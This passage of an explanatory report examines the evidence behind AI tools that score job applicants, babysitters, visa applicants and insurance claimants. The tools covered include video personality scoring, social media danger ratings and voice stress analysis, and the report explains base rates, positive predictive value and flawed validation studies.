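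### Glasses, a headscarf and a bookshelf

Software that analyses the video image can also respond to things unrelated to the applicant's behaviour. In 2021 reporters at the Bavarian public broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk tested software from Retorio, a Munich start-up, that scored applicants on the Big Five personality traits from a short video. An actress gave the same answers in the same manner each time, but her scores changed when she wore glasses or a headscarf. Placing a bookshelf in the background also changed an applicant's scores.

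Retorio answered that such things also influence people in an ordinary interview. They do, sometimes severely. When the economist Doris Weichselbaumer sent applications with photographs to German employers, a fictitious woman with a Turkish name got a positive response 13.5% of the time without a headscarf and 4.2% with one. But employers buy these tools partly to avoid such judgments, and Retorio's scores reflect them because the company had trained its software on human observers' impressions. If observers think better of people who sit in front of books, software that copies them will score those people higher.

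The test shows that the score depended partly on the setting of the video. It involved few people and a single product, in a version now more than five years old, so it can't show how often a bookshelf would change a hiring decision.

A year later, researchers and computer science students at the University of Cambridge made a similar point with a public website. It gives Big Five scores for a photograph, and the scores change when the visitor adjusts the picture's brightness, contrast and colour. The team built the model themselves, so the site shows how such models can fail but isn't evidence about any vendor's product. The risk is still realistic, because a cheap webcam or a dark room changes an image in much the same way.

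Scoring only the transcript removes these faults, but speech recognition can introduce others. In 2020 Allison Koenecke and colleagues found that five leading speech recognition systems got about 35% of words wrong for Black American speakers and 19% for white speakers. Speech recognition has improved since then, but when the software transcribes an applicant's words incorrectly, the applicant is still scored on an answer they didn't give. Nobody seems to have published a test of whether a current commercial product scores the same spoken answers differently when the accent or microphone changes.

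### Compared with human interviewers

Human interviews predict job performance better when they are structured. In a structured interview, every applicant gets the same job-related questions and the interviewer scores the answers on a fixed scale. In an unstructured one, the interviewer asks whatever comes to mind and forms an overall impression. The standard current figures come from Paul Sackett and colleagues, who re-examined decades of research in 2022. They put the correlation with job performance at 0.42 for structured interviews, the highest of any common selection method, and at 0.19 for unstructured ones. Personnel textbooks had long quoted 0.51 and 0.38. Sackett's team argued that earlier researchers had corrected too generously for the missing data on rejected applicants, though some specialists think the team corrects too little.

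These numbers are not directly comparable with HireVue's 0.24, because Sackett's team adjusted them, mainly for noise in the performance ratings. Liff and colleagues give the unadjusted figure for structured interviews as 0.32. Scaling the other figures in the same proportion gives a rough comparison:

| Method | Unadjusted correlation | Adjusted correlation | Hit rate, unadjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
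| Structured interview, human rater | 0.32 | 0.42 | 60% |
| HireVue's software | 0.24 | about 0.31 (estimate) | 58% |
| Unstructured interview | about 0.15 (estimate) | 0.19 | 55% |

On these figures, the software predicts performance less well than a structured human interview and better than a casual one. It would predict performance about as well as tests of cognitive ability, for which Sackett's team reports 0.31. But the figures for human interviews are based on far more research. The one for structured interviews draws on 105 results from many independent teams, while the software's draws on five from the vendor.

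Software is also more consistent and faster than human raters, which a correlation doesn't show. Liff and colleagues cite research in which two people interviewed the same applicant separately and their agreement was only 0.44. They calculate that an employer with 25,000 applicants a year would save 12,500 hours of rating, at half an hour per interview. But few employers would have people rate every interview. The realistic alternative at this stage is usually a short phone call or a quick look at the résumé, and the software may well be better than either.

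The case for the software is weaker for an employer that already runs structured interviews, because replacing them would probably save money but lose some accuracy. The size of that loss is uncertain because the software and human interviewers were evaluated on different groups of employees. HireVue's researchers had no independent human ratings of the 1,124 employees' interviews, so they could not check whether a trained person watching the same recordings would have predicted performance better.

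## Danger ratings from social media, and the problem of rare events

A score only slightly better than chance can help an employer who hires thousands of people, but it is of little use for finding someone dangerous. Very few babysitters will ever hurt a child, so software meant to identify those who will has to pick out a handful of people among thousands without wrongly flagging many of the others. In 2018 a Californian start-up called Predictim began selling parents such a service.

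### Predictim's babysitter ratings

Predictim charged $24.99 for a report on one babysitter. According to VentureBeat's launch coverage, the software searched years of tweets, Facebook posts and Instagram photographs for warning signs and showed the overall risk on a gauge from green to red. It also rated each sitter from 1 (lowest risk) to 5 for drug abuse, bullying and harassment, explicit content, and being disrespectful or having a "bad attitude".

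Joel Simonoff, Predictim's chief technology officer, explained the method in Gizmodo's *Predictim Claims Its AI Can Flag ‘Risky’ Babysitters*. The software turned the words of each post into a list of numbers representing their context. A neural network then classified the post, for example as aggressive, abusive or polite, and other models turned these classifications into risk levels. An analyst reviewed any rating of 3 or more.

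A neural network can learn to recognize aggressive posts from examples that people have labeled. Learning to predict a babysitter's risk from posts requires a record of which sitters went on to mistreat children. Predictim advertised training on "more than 6 billion data points", according to NDTV, but its founders refused to tell Gizmodo where the data came from.

The service became widely known in November 2018 through Harwell's Washington Post article *Wanted*, which described a mother near Los Angeles who had scanned a 24-year-old sitter, Malissa Nielsen, whom she already trusted. Nielsen got a 2 for both bullying and disrespect. The report didn't include the reasons, because Predictim showed parents the offending posts only at higher ratings, and the mother began to have doubts. Nielsen had agreed to the scan thinking the parents would read her posts themselves, and nobody had told her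 the result. Refusing would have been difficult, because Predictim told sitters that the parent could not hire them until they complied. By the time Gizmodo tried the service, Predictim had stopped asking sitters for permission, which parents had found awkward.

Gizmodo's reporter scanned seven people, including the family's babysitter, Kianah Stover, and a friend who wrote comedy for a living. Stover got a 3 for disrespect, based on posts that included a joke about make-up and a rude remark about a television drama, and the human reviewer let the rating stand. The comedian, whose feed was full of obscene jokes about politicians, got a 2 for disrespect and the best possible rating for everything else. Stover is Black and the comedian is white. Comparing two people can't establish racial bias, and another Black friend got the lowest risk rating in every category, but the comparison suggests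 that the software measured disrespect poorly.

According to the security company Sophos, Predictim's chief executive, Sal Parsa, answered critics by saying that everyone looks people up online and "We're just automating this process". Parents do search for sitters' names, and many would welcome help, but a parent who finds the make-up joke can see that it is a joke, which a score of 2 doesn't show. Parsa also told Gizmodo that the product did not predict whether someone would be a good or bad babysitter, but its dashboard described some sitters as having a "high likelihood of being a bad hire". A marketing document said that the parents of an injured baby in Kentucky would never have left her with the sitter if they had been able to use Predictim.

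Facebook had already cut most of Predictim's access to its data, citing a ban on using personal information to decide job eligibility. Twitter followed after the article appeared. Parsa told CBS News that the company would continue using publicly available data (*AI babysitting service Predictim vows to stay online*). In December, however, Predictim stopped producing scans, offered refunds and postponed its full launch indefinitely, Harwell reported in *AI start-up that screens babysitters halts launch, citing heavy backlash*.

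### Two sitters chosen after the fact

Predictim's main evidence that it could recognise dangerous people was a test on two babysitters whom prosecutors had already charged with harming children. According to Sophos, the company said its software rated them "very dangerous".

A program that gave every sitter in America that rating would have passed the same test. Faception's claim about the Paris attackers had the same flaw. Predictim's founders also knew the answer before they ran the scan, and the public could not know how many other cases they had tried. Predictim searched the web and criminal databases as well as social media, so a scan made after an arrest could pick up the arrest or news of it, which may have influenced the result.

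Even without these problems, two cases would be weak evidence. A tool that catches only a quarter of dangerous sitters would catch two out of two about 6% of the time. Researchers have criticised risk tools built on far more evidence. The Scientific American article *A Widely Used Criminal Justice Algorithm For Assessing Child Pornography Recidivism* objects that one such tool's developers studied 266 offenders, of whom only 29 reoffended, which is too few for a stable model.

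A convincing test would score a large group of sitters using only posts from before any accusation, seal the scores, and later compare them with what happened. If one sitter in a thousand is dangerous, the test would need about 100,000 sitters to include 100 dangerous ones. No small start-up could afford that, which explains the lack of evidence, but the ratings remain unproven.

### How many flagged sitters would be dangerous?

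Suppose that 10 of 10,000 babysitters are dangerous, and that a tool flags 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. It would flag 9 dangerous sitters and about 500 safe ones (5% of 9,990), so fewer than 2% of the sitters it flagged would be dangerous.

That last figure is the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged people who have the property the tool looks for. It depends on the share p of all sitters who are dangerous (the base rate), the share s of dangerous sitters whom the tool flags, and the share f of safe sitters whom it flags.

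PPV = s × p / (s × p + f × (1 − p))

With s at 90% and f at 5%, the base rate makes an enormous difference:

| Dangerous sitters per 10,000 | Dangerous and flagged | Safe but flagged | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 500 | 0.2% |
| 10 | 9 | 500 | 1.8% |
| 100 | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 450 | 67% |

The tool has the same error rates in every row. A flag always multiplies the odds that a sitter is dangerous by 18 (90% divided by 5%), but if very few sitters are dangerous, the odds are still low after a flag. A flag is more likely to be right than wrong only when more than about 5% of sitters are dangerous.

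Nobody has measured the base rate for babysitters, and the accuracy figures are assumed too, generously. If scores followed bell curves among both safe and dangerous sitters, a tool this accurate would identify the dangerous sitter in 98% of pairs with one of each. Kosinski's network was right for 72% of pairs when it guessed people's politics from profile pictures. A danger rating of that quality, set to flag the same 5% of safe sitters, would catch about 2 of the 10 dangerous sitters, and only about one in 240 flagged sitters would be dangerous.

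The imaginary tool could still be advertised as 95% accurate, because nearly all sitters are safe and it clears most of those. But a program that cleared every sitter would be 99.9% accurate.

Under the same bell-curve assumption, a stricter tool that flagged only 0.1% of safe sitters instead of 5% would raise the PPV to 30%, but it would miss more than half of the dangerous ones. A second check can also help if its errors are independent of the first check's. Two independent checks of the assumed quality would bring the PPV to about 25%. An analyst who rereads the same tweets is hardly independent, but someone who calls a sitter's previous employers comes much closer.

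A parent could reasonably decide that even a 2% chance is too high when another sitter is available. If the tool worked as assumed, choosing an unflagged sitter would reduce the risk from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 9,500. But the 500 safe sitters who were flagged would lose work.

Illinois stopped using a child protection prediction tool in 2017 after it had missed several children who died and given far too many others a 90% or greater risk of death or injury, according to the ACLU of Washington. If those ratings had been accurate, at least nine in ten of the children who received them would have died or been injured. Staff could not pick out the children in real danger among so many alerts.

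### Finding a threat and predicting conduct

Companies that screen social media for employers now mostly avoid an overall danger rating. According to Fama's *Our Product*, its software searches more than 10,000 public sources for eight kinds of misconduct in text, images and video, including threats, violence, harassment, intolerance and drugs. Customers choose which kinds to include. Fama requires the candidate's consent and says it removes information about protected characteristics such as race. According to *AI-Powered Social Media Screening*, its competitor Ferretly offers similar searches covering 14 categories of behaviour, with optional human review, and leaves the decision to the customer.

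If a product reports that an account posted a threat on 3 May, the employer can open the post, see whether it is a threat and ask the candidate about it. False alarms are only an inconvenience if somebody checks them. An employer may also have good reason to reject someone who has threatened a colleague, whether or not the threat predicts anything.

The marketing goes further and makes predictions about people. Fama's *FAQ* promises "early warning signs" of misconduct and a more accurate view of how someone might behave at work. Fama also promotes a report with the line "what they post is who you'll get", and Ferretly says that ordinary background checks reveal nothing about a person's character. Checking the post can't confirm these predictions. Fama reports that 1 in 15 candidates showed signs of misconduct online, but that is the share it flagged. To test its predictions, Fama would have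 to follow flagged and unflagged people into their jobs and count how many in each group harassed someone or stole.

The closest independent study tested recruiters instead of software. In the study, reported in 2016 by Chad Van Iddekinge and colleagues, recruiters rated the Facebook pages of 416 students who were applying for jobs. The ratings did not usefully predict supervisors' later judgments of the students' work (correlations ranged from -0.13 to -0.04), and they tended to favour women and white applicants. The recruiters judged general suitability, so a search limited to violent threats might do better.

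The FBI reported in 2018 that more than half of 63 active shooters it had studied had revealed their intent to someone beforehand. Defenders of such a search can cite this finding, and it is a good reason to take threats seriously. But it is an estimate of s in the formula, the share of attackers who give a warning. An employer can't learn from it what share of people who post something threatening will attack anyone, which must be far smaller.

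Detecting the threat correctly is itself difficult. The law firm Fisher Phillips, in *Employers Turn to AI to Screen Candidates’ Social Media*, warns employers about slang, sarcasm, memes, switching between dialects, and posts by a different person with the same name. It gives no error rates, and evidence on how often commercial screening products make these mistakes is hard to find. Researchers have measured some of them in other software:

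- On dialect, Maarten Sap and colleagues (2019) found that models trained on widely used collections of offensive tweets were up to twice as likely to label tweets by African Americans as offensive. The people who labelled the training tweets had misjudged the dialect, so leaving race out of the inputs, as Predictim said it did, wouldn't correct this.
- On irony, 43 teams competed in 2018 to recognise ironic tweets. The winning system labelled about 73% of the test tweets correctly, when calling none of them ironic would have been right for 60%. Current language models are presumably much better, but they still can't see a private joke's history.
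- On identity, the credit bureau TransUnion marked 8,185 people as potential matches for a US government list of terrorists and drug traffickers after comparing only first and last names. Their case reached the Supreme Court in 2021.

Ferretly advertises verified matches between profiles and people, and claims in its own comparison chart that its rivals don't offer them. A buyer should want evidence that the matches are correct before anything else, because even perfect threat detection is useless if someone else posted the threats.

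### How well rich data predict individual lives

Predictim's problem may simply have been poor data. Several large studies have used much better data to test how well anyone can predict what will happen to a person.

The best-known test of how well life outcomes can be predicted is the Fragile Families Challenge, described in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020). It used a study of children born in large American cities around 2000. Researchers had interviewed parents, teachers and children, visited homes and given tests, producing 12,942 variables on 4,242 families by the time the children were nine. The organisers also had data from age 15 that no outsider had seen. They released six outcomes from these data for half of the families and withheld the other half to score predictions. The outcomes were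 the child's school grades and grit, the household's material hardship and eviction, and a caregiver's layoff and job training.

Each of the 160 teams could use any method. The organisers scored predictions by

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared errors from guessing the average)

so 0 means no better than giving every family the average from the training data, and 1 means perfect prediction. The best entries reached about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. An R² of 0.2 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.45, or a hit rate of 65%. That is higher than many results for personality tools, but it took thousands of variables and the best of 160 attempts. A simple model with four variables chosen by an expert did only slightly worse.

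Evictions and layoffs, like dangerous babysitters, are rare and therefore hard to predict. The models were accurate for families that did not experience one of these events and badly wrong for families that did. Using different methods hardly changed this, and the teams' predictions were closer to one another than the best of them was to the actual outcomes.

To find out why, researchers went back to 40 of the families. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, divide the average squared error into two parts:

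prediction error = variation among people with identical data + error in estimating those people's average

More training cases or a better algorithm can reduce only the error in estimating the average outcome for people whose data look identical. Those people's outcomes will still vary around the average unless somebody collects different data, and some of the variation comes from events that happen after the prediction is made. One girl's grades fell after her father died and her mother became depressed, which happened long after the last data used for her prediction were collected. A boy with a predicted grade average of 3.15 got 1.75 in a term when he attended online school from the basement and played video games. He was getting As the next year, after he had moved back upstairs.

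In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) used the same study to predict 484 outcomes, in case the original six were an unlucky choice. They trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31% of the outcomes the chosen model did no better than guessing the average. The most predictable outcomes included height, weight, household income and whether the child's parents were married. Compared with using one well-chosen variable, the full approach typically raised R² by 0.01. The team had data on only 2,121 families, predicted six years ahead and did not try the newest methods, so larger datasets, shorter periods or newer methods could give better results.

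*Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a Dutch competition, with far more data, in which researchers tried to predict who would have a child within three years. One part used government records covering about 6 million people, 15% of whom had a child. The best model correctly identified 64% of the people who had a child and 91% of those who did not. Its PPV was 55%, so nearly half of the people it predicted would have a child did not. If 10 in 10,000 babysitters were dangerous, a tool that identified dangerous and safe babysitters at those same rates would have a PPV of 0.7%.

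A language model and a model designed to process life histories did no better than established methods. Accuracy barely improved beyond about 100,000 training cases. Chance limits accuracy somewhat, because couples who are alike in every way can take different times to conceive, but the researchers estimate that this explains only part of the errors. When the best model based on a survey of 1,382 people predicted that someone would have a child, it was right 91% of the time (its PPV), but it missed a third of the new parents. It relied heavily on the survey's question about whether people intended to have a child, and a babysitter who intends harm is unlikely to answer the equivalent question honestly.

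Some outcomes, such as death within a year, are easier to predict because the period is short and medical records document age and years of illness. *Deep learning-based prediction of one-year mortality in Finland* used records on 5.4 million people to predict who would die within a year, and the result is described in its title as "accurate but unfair". None of these studies used social media posts, which might contain clues that surveys and registers lack. A vendor who believes they do could show it with the same method, by predicting outcomes that the people building the model have never seen.

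### Dating checks and visa screening

Consumers can again buy checks on individuals, this time mainly on people they meet through dating apps. PeopleFinders, a company that sells public records, launched Stud or Dud in August 2026. According to Everything-PR's *AI Dating Safety Tool "Stud or Dud" Launched by PeopleFinders* (2026), a user enters a name, a phone number, or a first name and city. The service retrieves property, divorce, court and other records, gives each result a confidence rating and uses AI to summarise the results. It can also compare the records with what the person wrote in a dating profile.

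Stud or Dud mostly retrieves records to answer factual questions, such as whether a person who claims to be single is still married. Americans reported over $1.16 billion in losses to romance scams in the first nine months of 2025, so checking whether somebody exists under the name they give is clearly useful. But the company's sample report also labels its fictional subject "Low Risk" overall, which goes beyond records to a judgment about the person. Most people who will mistreat a partner have no court record that would reveal it. The company states in its terms that the service is not a "safety determination".

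Sus AI combines retrieval and inference more openly. A promotional article by Pygas (2026), *Sus AI Is Turning the People-Search Market Into a Real-Time People Check*, says that it retrieves court records and sex-offender registrations and scans social media profiles for "red flags and inconsistencies", which requires inference. The company claims 97% accuracy without specifying what the figure measures. If it means that the records belong to the right person 97% of the time, then 300 of every 10,000 reports describe somebody else. If it means that the service correctly judges whether someone is dangerous 97% of the time, then at the base rate used above it would be less accurate than a program that cleared everybody.

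In 2017 US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) asked companies for software that would search social media and other sources and estimate whether a visa applicant would become a "positively contributing member of society" or intended to commit a crime or terrorist act. Fifty-four computer scientists and other experts wrote to the government that no method existed for making these predictions. They pointed out that terrorism is so rare that even the most accurate possible model would flag many innocent people. ICE dropped the requirement for predictive software in May 2018 and decided to hire people instead.

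The government still expanded its collection of social media data. Since 2019 the State Department has required nearly all visa applicants to list their social media accounts, a rule it expected to affect about 15 million people a year. In March 2025 Axios reported that the department would use AI to help review the accounts of student visa holders for apparent support of Hamas. A search can find posts that mention Hamas, but the system must then infer whether the author supports Hamas, opposes the war in Gaza or is quoting someone else, and irony, dialect and context make that difficult. If a system screened all 15 million visa applicants and misread 1% of the innocent ones, it would wrongly flag about 150,000 people a year.

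## Stress, deceit and risk inferred from the voice

Sellers of voice analysis tools have offered them to police forces questioning suspects, insurers handling claims and governments vetting refugees. The tools need only a few spoken answers. Many analyse the sound and ignore the words, so a "yes" or "no" is enough to produce a result.

Suppose a driver reports a stolen car, answers an automated question about it, and the software flags the answer. The flag is evidence of fraud only if four assumptions hold:

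1. Lying causes a reaction in the body.
2. The reaction changes the voice.
3. Software can tell this change from similar changes with other causes.
4. People whose voices show the change are more likely to do what the buyer fears, such as filing a false claim.

Lying makes many people tense, but a practised liar may stay calm, and an honest person may be tense for other reasons, such as fear of not being believed. According to Science News' *The Truth Hurts*, the US National Research Council concluded in 2003 that the reactions a polygraph records, such as a faster pulse, can reveal stress but can't pinpoint deception.

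The evidence that a bodily reaction can affect the voice is better. Tomassi (2025), in *Autonomic arousal during speech production and sensorimotor adaptation*, describes several ways this can happen. Arousal changes breathing, which supplies the air for speech. Nerves that prepare the body for action also run to the larynx, and stimulating such nerves alters the sensitivity of receptors in the mouth and jaw. But knowing these mechanisms isn't enough to predict how the voice will sound. Tomassi, Turashvili and colleagues, in *Investigating cognitive load and autonomic arousal during voice production*, describe the relationship between arousal and the voice as "unclear".

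These tools are weakest at distinguishing lies from other causes of stress. Mitchell Sommers, who directs a speech laboratory at Washington University in St. Louis, told Science News that nobody has found an acoustic signature "unique to deception". The driver may sound tense because the car is gone and the rent is due. Even a genuine reaction to a question may be unrelated to the risk. An Afghan recruit who reacts to a question about insurgents may be an insurgent, or insurgents may have threatened his family.

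Correlations multiply along such a chain, as they did for personality scores and job performance, so if two links were 0.5 each, the voice would correlate with lying at only 0.25. A vendor could support its claim without proving every link by showing that the people its software flags lied more often than the people it clears.

### Two voice analysers in an Oklahoma jail

Researchers have tested older voice analysis products. American police departments had spent an estimated $16 million on voice stress analysis by 2007, and two programs were especially popular. The Computer Voice Stress Analyzer (CVSA) supposedly detects inaudible "microtremors" in a liar's voice. Layered Voice Analysis (LVA), from the Israeli company Nemesysco, supposedly uses more than 8,000 algorithms to detect excitement, stress and inner conflict.

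In *Assessing the Validity of Voice Stress Analysis Tools in a Jail Setting*, Damphousse, Pointon and colleagues (2007) used the programs while asking 319 people who had just been arrested whether they had recently taken any of five drugs. A urine test then showed who had lied. The interviewers, who had a week's training, interpreted the programs' output, and so did experts who train the programs' users. The table pools the answers for all five drugs.

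| Program and interpreter | Lies flagged | Truthful answers flagged | Flags that were lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSA, interviewers | 20% | 10% | 17% |
| CVSA, expert | 19% | 27% | 6% |
| LVA, interviewers | 15% | 5% | 24% |
| LVA, experts | 4% | 7% | 6% |

Even the best result missed four lies in five. About 9% of all answers were lies, but fewer than 9% of the answers the experts flagged were. The interviewers did somewhat better than random, but they had questioned the arrestees themselves and may have noticed other clues. Pooling the results for different drugs can also create a false relationship, for example if people both lied more and sounded tenser when asked about cocaine. When Damphousse and colleagues analysed each drug separately, the only significant results were for LVA on two drugs that very few people had lied about.

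The National Institute of Justice (2008) reports that the programs detected 15% of lies about drug use, averaged with each drug counted equally, and describes them as no better than flipping a coin. High overall accuracy can hide this poor performance. Interviewers using Layered Voice Analysis (LVA) classified 87% of answers correctly, but they would have been right 91% of the time if they had believed everybody.

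The programs also had poor reliability. For individual drugs, the experts' and interviewers' verdicts correlated at only 0.11 to 0.52, and the CVSA expert could not reach a verdict on about half of the output.

A University of Florida team got similar results in a laboratory, after training on both programs and working with company representatives. The researchers raised the stakes by having volunteers make statements they strongly disagreed with, on subjects such as gun control, and telling them to expect an electric shock. One program detected lies at about the chance rate. The other did somewhat better, but both flagged true statements about as often as lies.

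Nemesysco's chief executive, Amir Liberman, told Science News that LVA can distinguish stress from lies, but said he could not disclose how. He said results depend heavily on the circumstances and the interrogator. Eriksson and Lacerda (2007), in *Charlatanry in forensic speech science*, had found no scientific evidence for the makers' claims about such devices. The journal later removed the article from its website after Nemesysco complained that it was inaccurate and defamatory. According to Physics Today's *Voice analyzer paper sparks lawsuit threat* (2009), 25 local governments in Britain were by then using the technology to look for fraud. The Department for Work and Pensions decided against it in 2010, after pilots failed to show that it worked consistently.

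The devices may still deter people from lying. In the jail study, 14% of arrestees with drugs in their urine denied taking any. In a survey three years earlier that used the same procedure without a voice analyser, 40% of such arrestees did. Other differences between the two groups may explain part of the gap, but people probably do lie less when they believe a machine can catch them, whether or not it can.

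### From AC Global Risk to Clearspeed

Clearspeed, the best-funded current example, began as AC Global Risk. Inknowvation's *AI-Enabled Voice Vetting to Mitigate Foreign Security Threats* lists a US Air Force award to "AC Global Risk Inc (AKA: Clearspeed)", and Clearspeed's *Request a Demo* page gives an AC Global Risk email address.

In 2018 The Intercept described the company's product as a ten-minute telephone interview that placed people on a scale from low to high risk. The company advertised contracts with US Special Operations Command and with the security teams of Apple, Facebook, Google and Palantir. It had also offered to assess refugees and visa applicants for the Trump administration's "extreme vetting" programme. It did not answer The Intercept's questions about how the technology worked.

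Björn Schuller, a leading researcher on emotion in speech, told The Intercept that nobody could detect lies from the voice with more than 70% accuracy, which he said was about as good as an average person. People may be less accurate than that. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo pooled 206 studies in 2006 and found that people correctly distinguished lies from truths only 54% of the time. A voice tool therefore wouldn't have to be very accurate to detect lies better than a claims handler.

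The interview is now shorter, with three to five questions. According to Clearspeed's *Technology*, the brain's reaction to a question with something at stake causes involuntary changes in the voice that signal risk in more than 60 languages. The software assesses these changes against a proprietary data set. Clearspeed has not said which changes it measures. SiliconANGLE's *Clearspeed raises $60M to expand voice-based risk assessment platform* (2025) lists tone, cadence, hesitation and stress, but the company denies measuring stress.

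Clearspeed had raised $110 million by June 2025, and its customers include the insurers Zurich and Allianz, according to Digital Insurance's *Meet the insurtech* (2025). Manjit Rana, who runs its insurance business, told The Broker News (2026) that the company works with most major property and casualty insurers in Britain and that probation services also use its technology. The Air Force award was worth $3.2 million, mostly for screening contractors at a base in Africa. In Uganda, more than 600 wildlife rangers and recruits answered the company's questions about poaching, according to Deutsche Bank. Two members of the US Congress have suggested that such technology could help vet visa applicants, Fox Business reported in 2026.

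### What does the 97% measure?

Clearspeed advertises an accuracy rate above 97% on its *Defense* page and traces the figure to its work for Special Operations Command in 2018, when it screened 715 Afghan commando recruits in 20 hours. The company says it flagged everyone whom the existing vetting process considered at risk. It says it also flagged eight people whom that process had missed and who were "confirmed" as high risk, and three who deserted after learning they had been flagged. It reports no false negatives, meaning that it cleared nobody dangerous.

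Finding out whether the software missed any infiltrators would require establishing the loyalty of every recruit it cleared. Agreement with the existing process isn't enough, because the company promotes its product on the grounds that this process was unreliable. The three deserters may have been infiltrators, or they may have feared what would happen to anyone under suspicion. The eight extra cases are better evidence if investigators confirmed them independently, but the company doesn't explain how they did so or how it calculated the 97%. If no more than 21 of the 715 recruits were dangerous, a program that cleared everybody would have been over 97% accurate.

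Another Clearspeed executive, Scott Moore, has given the figure a different meaning. According to Business Intelligence Group's *Voice Screening* (2026), Moore said that the company had achieved 97% accuracy in detecting a neurophysiological response, checked against Defense Department data. He added that the system always detects whether the reaction is present and that the only variable is what triggered it. An insurer, however, needs to know what triggered it. If 1% of claims were fraudulent, even software that detected fraud itself with 97% accuracy would be wrong about roughly three in four of the claims it flagged.

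Moore also described an insurer that assumes 3% of its claims are fraudulent until Clearspeed shows that the number might be 10%. The software typically clears about 90% of people, so 10% is also roughly the share it flags. The insurer would have to investigate the flagged claims to learn how many are fraudulent. If the true share were 3%, about seven in ten flagged claimants would be honest even if the software caught every fraudulent claim.

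No independent test of Clearspeed's accuracy appears to be public. The Air Force award record mentions peer-reviewed articles and "a recently completed formal study" but doesn't identify them.

### Clearspeed's denial that it detects lies

Ng-See-Quan (2025), writing for the company in *How Clearspeed differs from the polygraph*, says that the technology "does not measure truthfulness, detect deception, or understand intent". According to the article, it identifies risk and the customer decides what to do next. Three months later, in Insurance Times' *Manjit Rana* (2025), Rana said that signals "fly around in the brain" when someone lies, and that the technology detects and measures them.

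The denial matters legally because US law restricts lie detectors at work, but it makes little difference to a claimant. One of Rana's sample questions about a stolen car is "Do you know where the car is now?" If the claimant says no and the software flags the answer, the obvious suspicion is that the answer is false.

Rana compares the product to an airport metal detector, which doesn't stop anyone from flying and only shows who needs a second check. A second check is milder than a rejected claim, but it can still delay a payment that somebody needs. Claimants who refuse to record their voice can also face further investigation. Airport staff can test a metal detector by carrying metal through it. The equivalent test for an insurer would be the blind comparison of flagged and cleared claims described earlier.

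Allianz has reported good results without publishing such a test. *Chief claims officer lifts the lid on how Allianz caught £93m* (Curtis, 2026) reports that the insurer identified £92.6 million of fraud in the first half of 2025 across all its detection methods. Matt Cox, its chief claims officer, said Clearspeed had found a large proportion of fraud that other techniques would have missed, but he gave no figure. According to The Broker News, Allianz's British business also settled 59% more claims immediately and saved 36% more per claim on fraud.

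These benefits may be real even if the flags are inaccurate. Clearing nine claims in ten at random would also speed up payments. Cox said that some people abandon their claims partway through because Allianz has made fraud difficult. This resembles the deterrent effect in the jail, though some of those people may have had honest claims. Allianz could measure the deterrent by asking a random group of claimants the same questions without analysing their answers. Cox recalled initially telling Allianz staff, "you don't know how it works, but you need to trust it".

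### Cigna's one-minute stress test

A stress rating should be easier to check than a fraud rating, because people can report how stressed they feel. Cigna, an American health insurer, put the StressWaves Test online to rate stress from the sound and words of at least a minute of speech. Cigna promoted the test as "clinical grade", but Yawer, Liss and Berisha (2023) knew of no published validation data and ran their own test, reported in *Reliability and validity of a widely-available AI tool for assessment of stress*.

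Sixty adults at Arizona State University took Cigna's test twice in one session of ten minutes or less, in a quiet room with the same headset and computer. Each time they chose one of eight questions to answer. They also completed the Perceived Stress Scale, a standard ten-item questionnaire, either before or after the voice tests. They did not see their voice scores, so a worrying first result couldn't affect the second.

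The tool's repeat reliability, measured by the intraclass correlation, was -0.106. Identical scores would give 1, and a value around zero means that two scores from the same person were no more alike than scores from two different people. The researchers' standard for a clinical-grade test was 0.75. The tool also sorted people into low, moderate and high stress, and these categories were no more consistent.

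The average of each person's two voice scores correlated with the questionnaire at 0.20, which was not statistically significant. With only 60 people, the true correlation could plausibly be between just below zero and about 0.43, so the study doesn't rule out a weak relationship. But a single score that changes this much within ten minutes isn't a reliable measure of a user's stress, although the tool presented it as how much pressure they were under "day-to-day".

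All but one of the participants answered a different question the second time they took Cigna's test. That may explain some of the inconsistency, but a stress score shouldn't depend on which question someone picks. Two of the three researchers own shares in a speech analytics company, and they offer their data to other academics who want to check the result.

### Why small speech studies look so accurate

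Published studies of similar software often report far better results, partly because they measure many features of the voice in few people. Suppose a team records 40 speakers and measures 1,000 features that have nothing to do with stress. About 50 of those features will correlate with stress by chance, with a coefficient above 0.31 or below -0.31. A model built from those 50 will look accurate on the same speakers but fail on new ones.

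Testing on new speakers exposes this error, but many researchers don't do it properly. In *The Illusion of Detection*, Sha, Qualter and colleagues re-examined 25 studies that used speech to detect depression, with reported accuracies of up to 99%. Twenty used the same collection of 189 interviews. In 12 of the studies, test data had leaked into the training data or there was a high risk that it had, usually because recordings of the same speakers appeared in both. The study of Reddit posts carried the same risk.

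Sha and colleagues measured how much it helps to test a model on the same speakers it was trained on. They ran a simple model 50 times with each arrangement. It detected 42% of depressed people when the speakers were different and 60% when they were the same, while false alarms stayed at 32%. Accuracy also ranged from 50% to 76% depending on the random number that started each run, so a team that ran the model once, or reported only its best run, could publish a very misleading figure. Only one of the 25 studies had repeated its work with different starting numbers.

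The team then tried several kinds of model on a larger American collection, with no speaker in both the training and test sets. For depression, the best model's detection rate was only eight percentage points above its false-alarm rate, a difference smaller than the typical variation between runs. The collection included only about 100 people with depression, so a larger collection might reveal a weak signal. This result concerns depression rather than deceit, but developers of stress and lie detectors can make the same mistakes with the same kinds of data.

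Yawer and colleagues argue that speech varies widely, both between people and from one occasion to the next, and that this limits what any model can infer from it. More training data may therefore not solve the problem.

### Stress does change the voice, but not in one way

The best recent evidence that everyday stress affects speech comes from Topalian, Elbeji and colleagues (2026), in *Voice Signatures of Momentary Psychological Stress in Real-Life Environments*. They analysed recordings that 4,155 English and French speakers made on their own devices. Participants rated their current stress from 1 to 5, read aloud a passage from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and held an "aah" for as long as they could. The researchers looked for vocal features associated with stress after controlling for age, illness, smoking, fatigue, depression and other influences.

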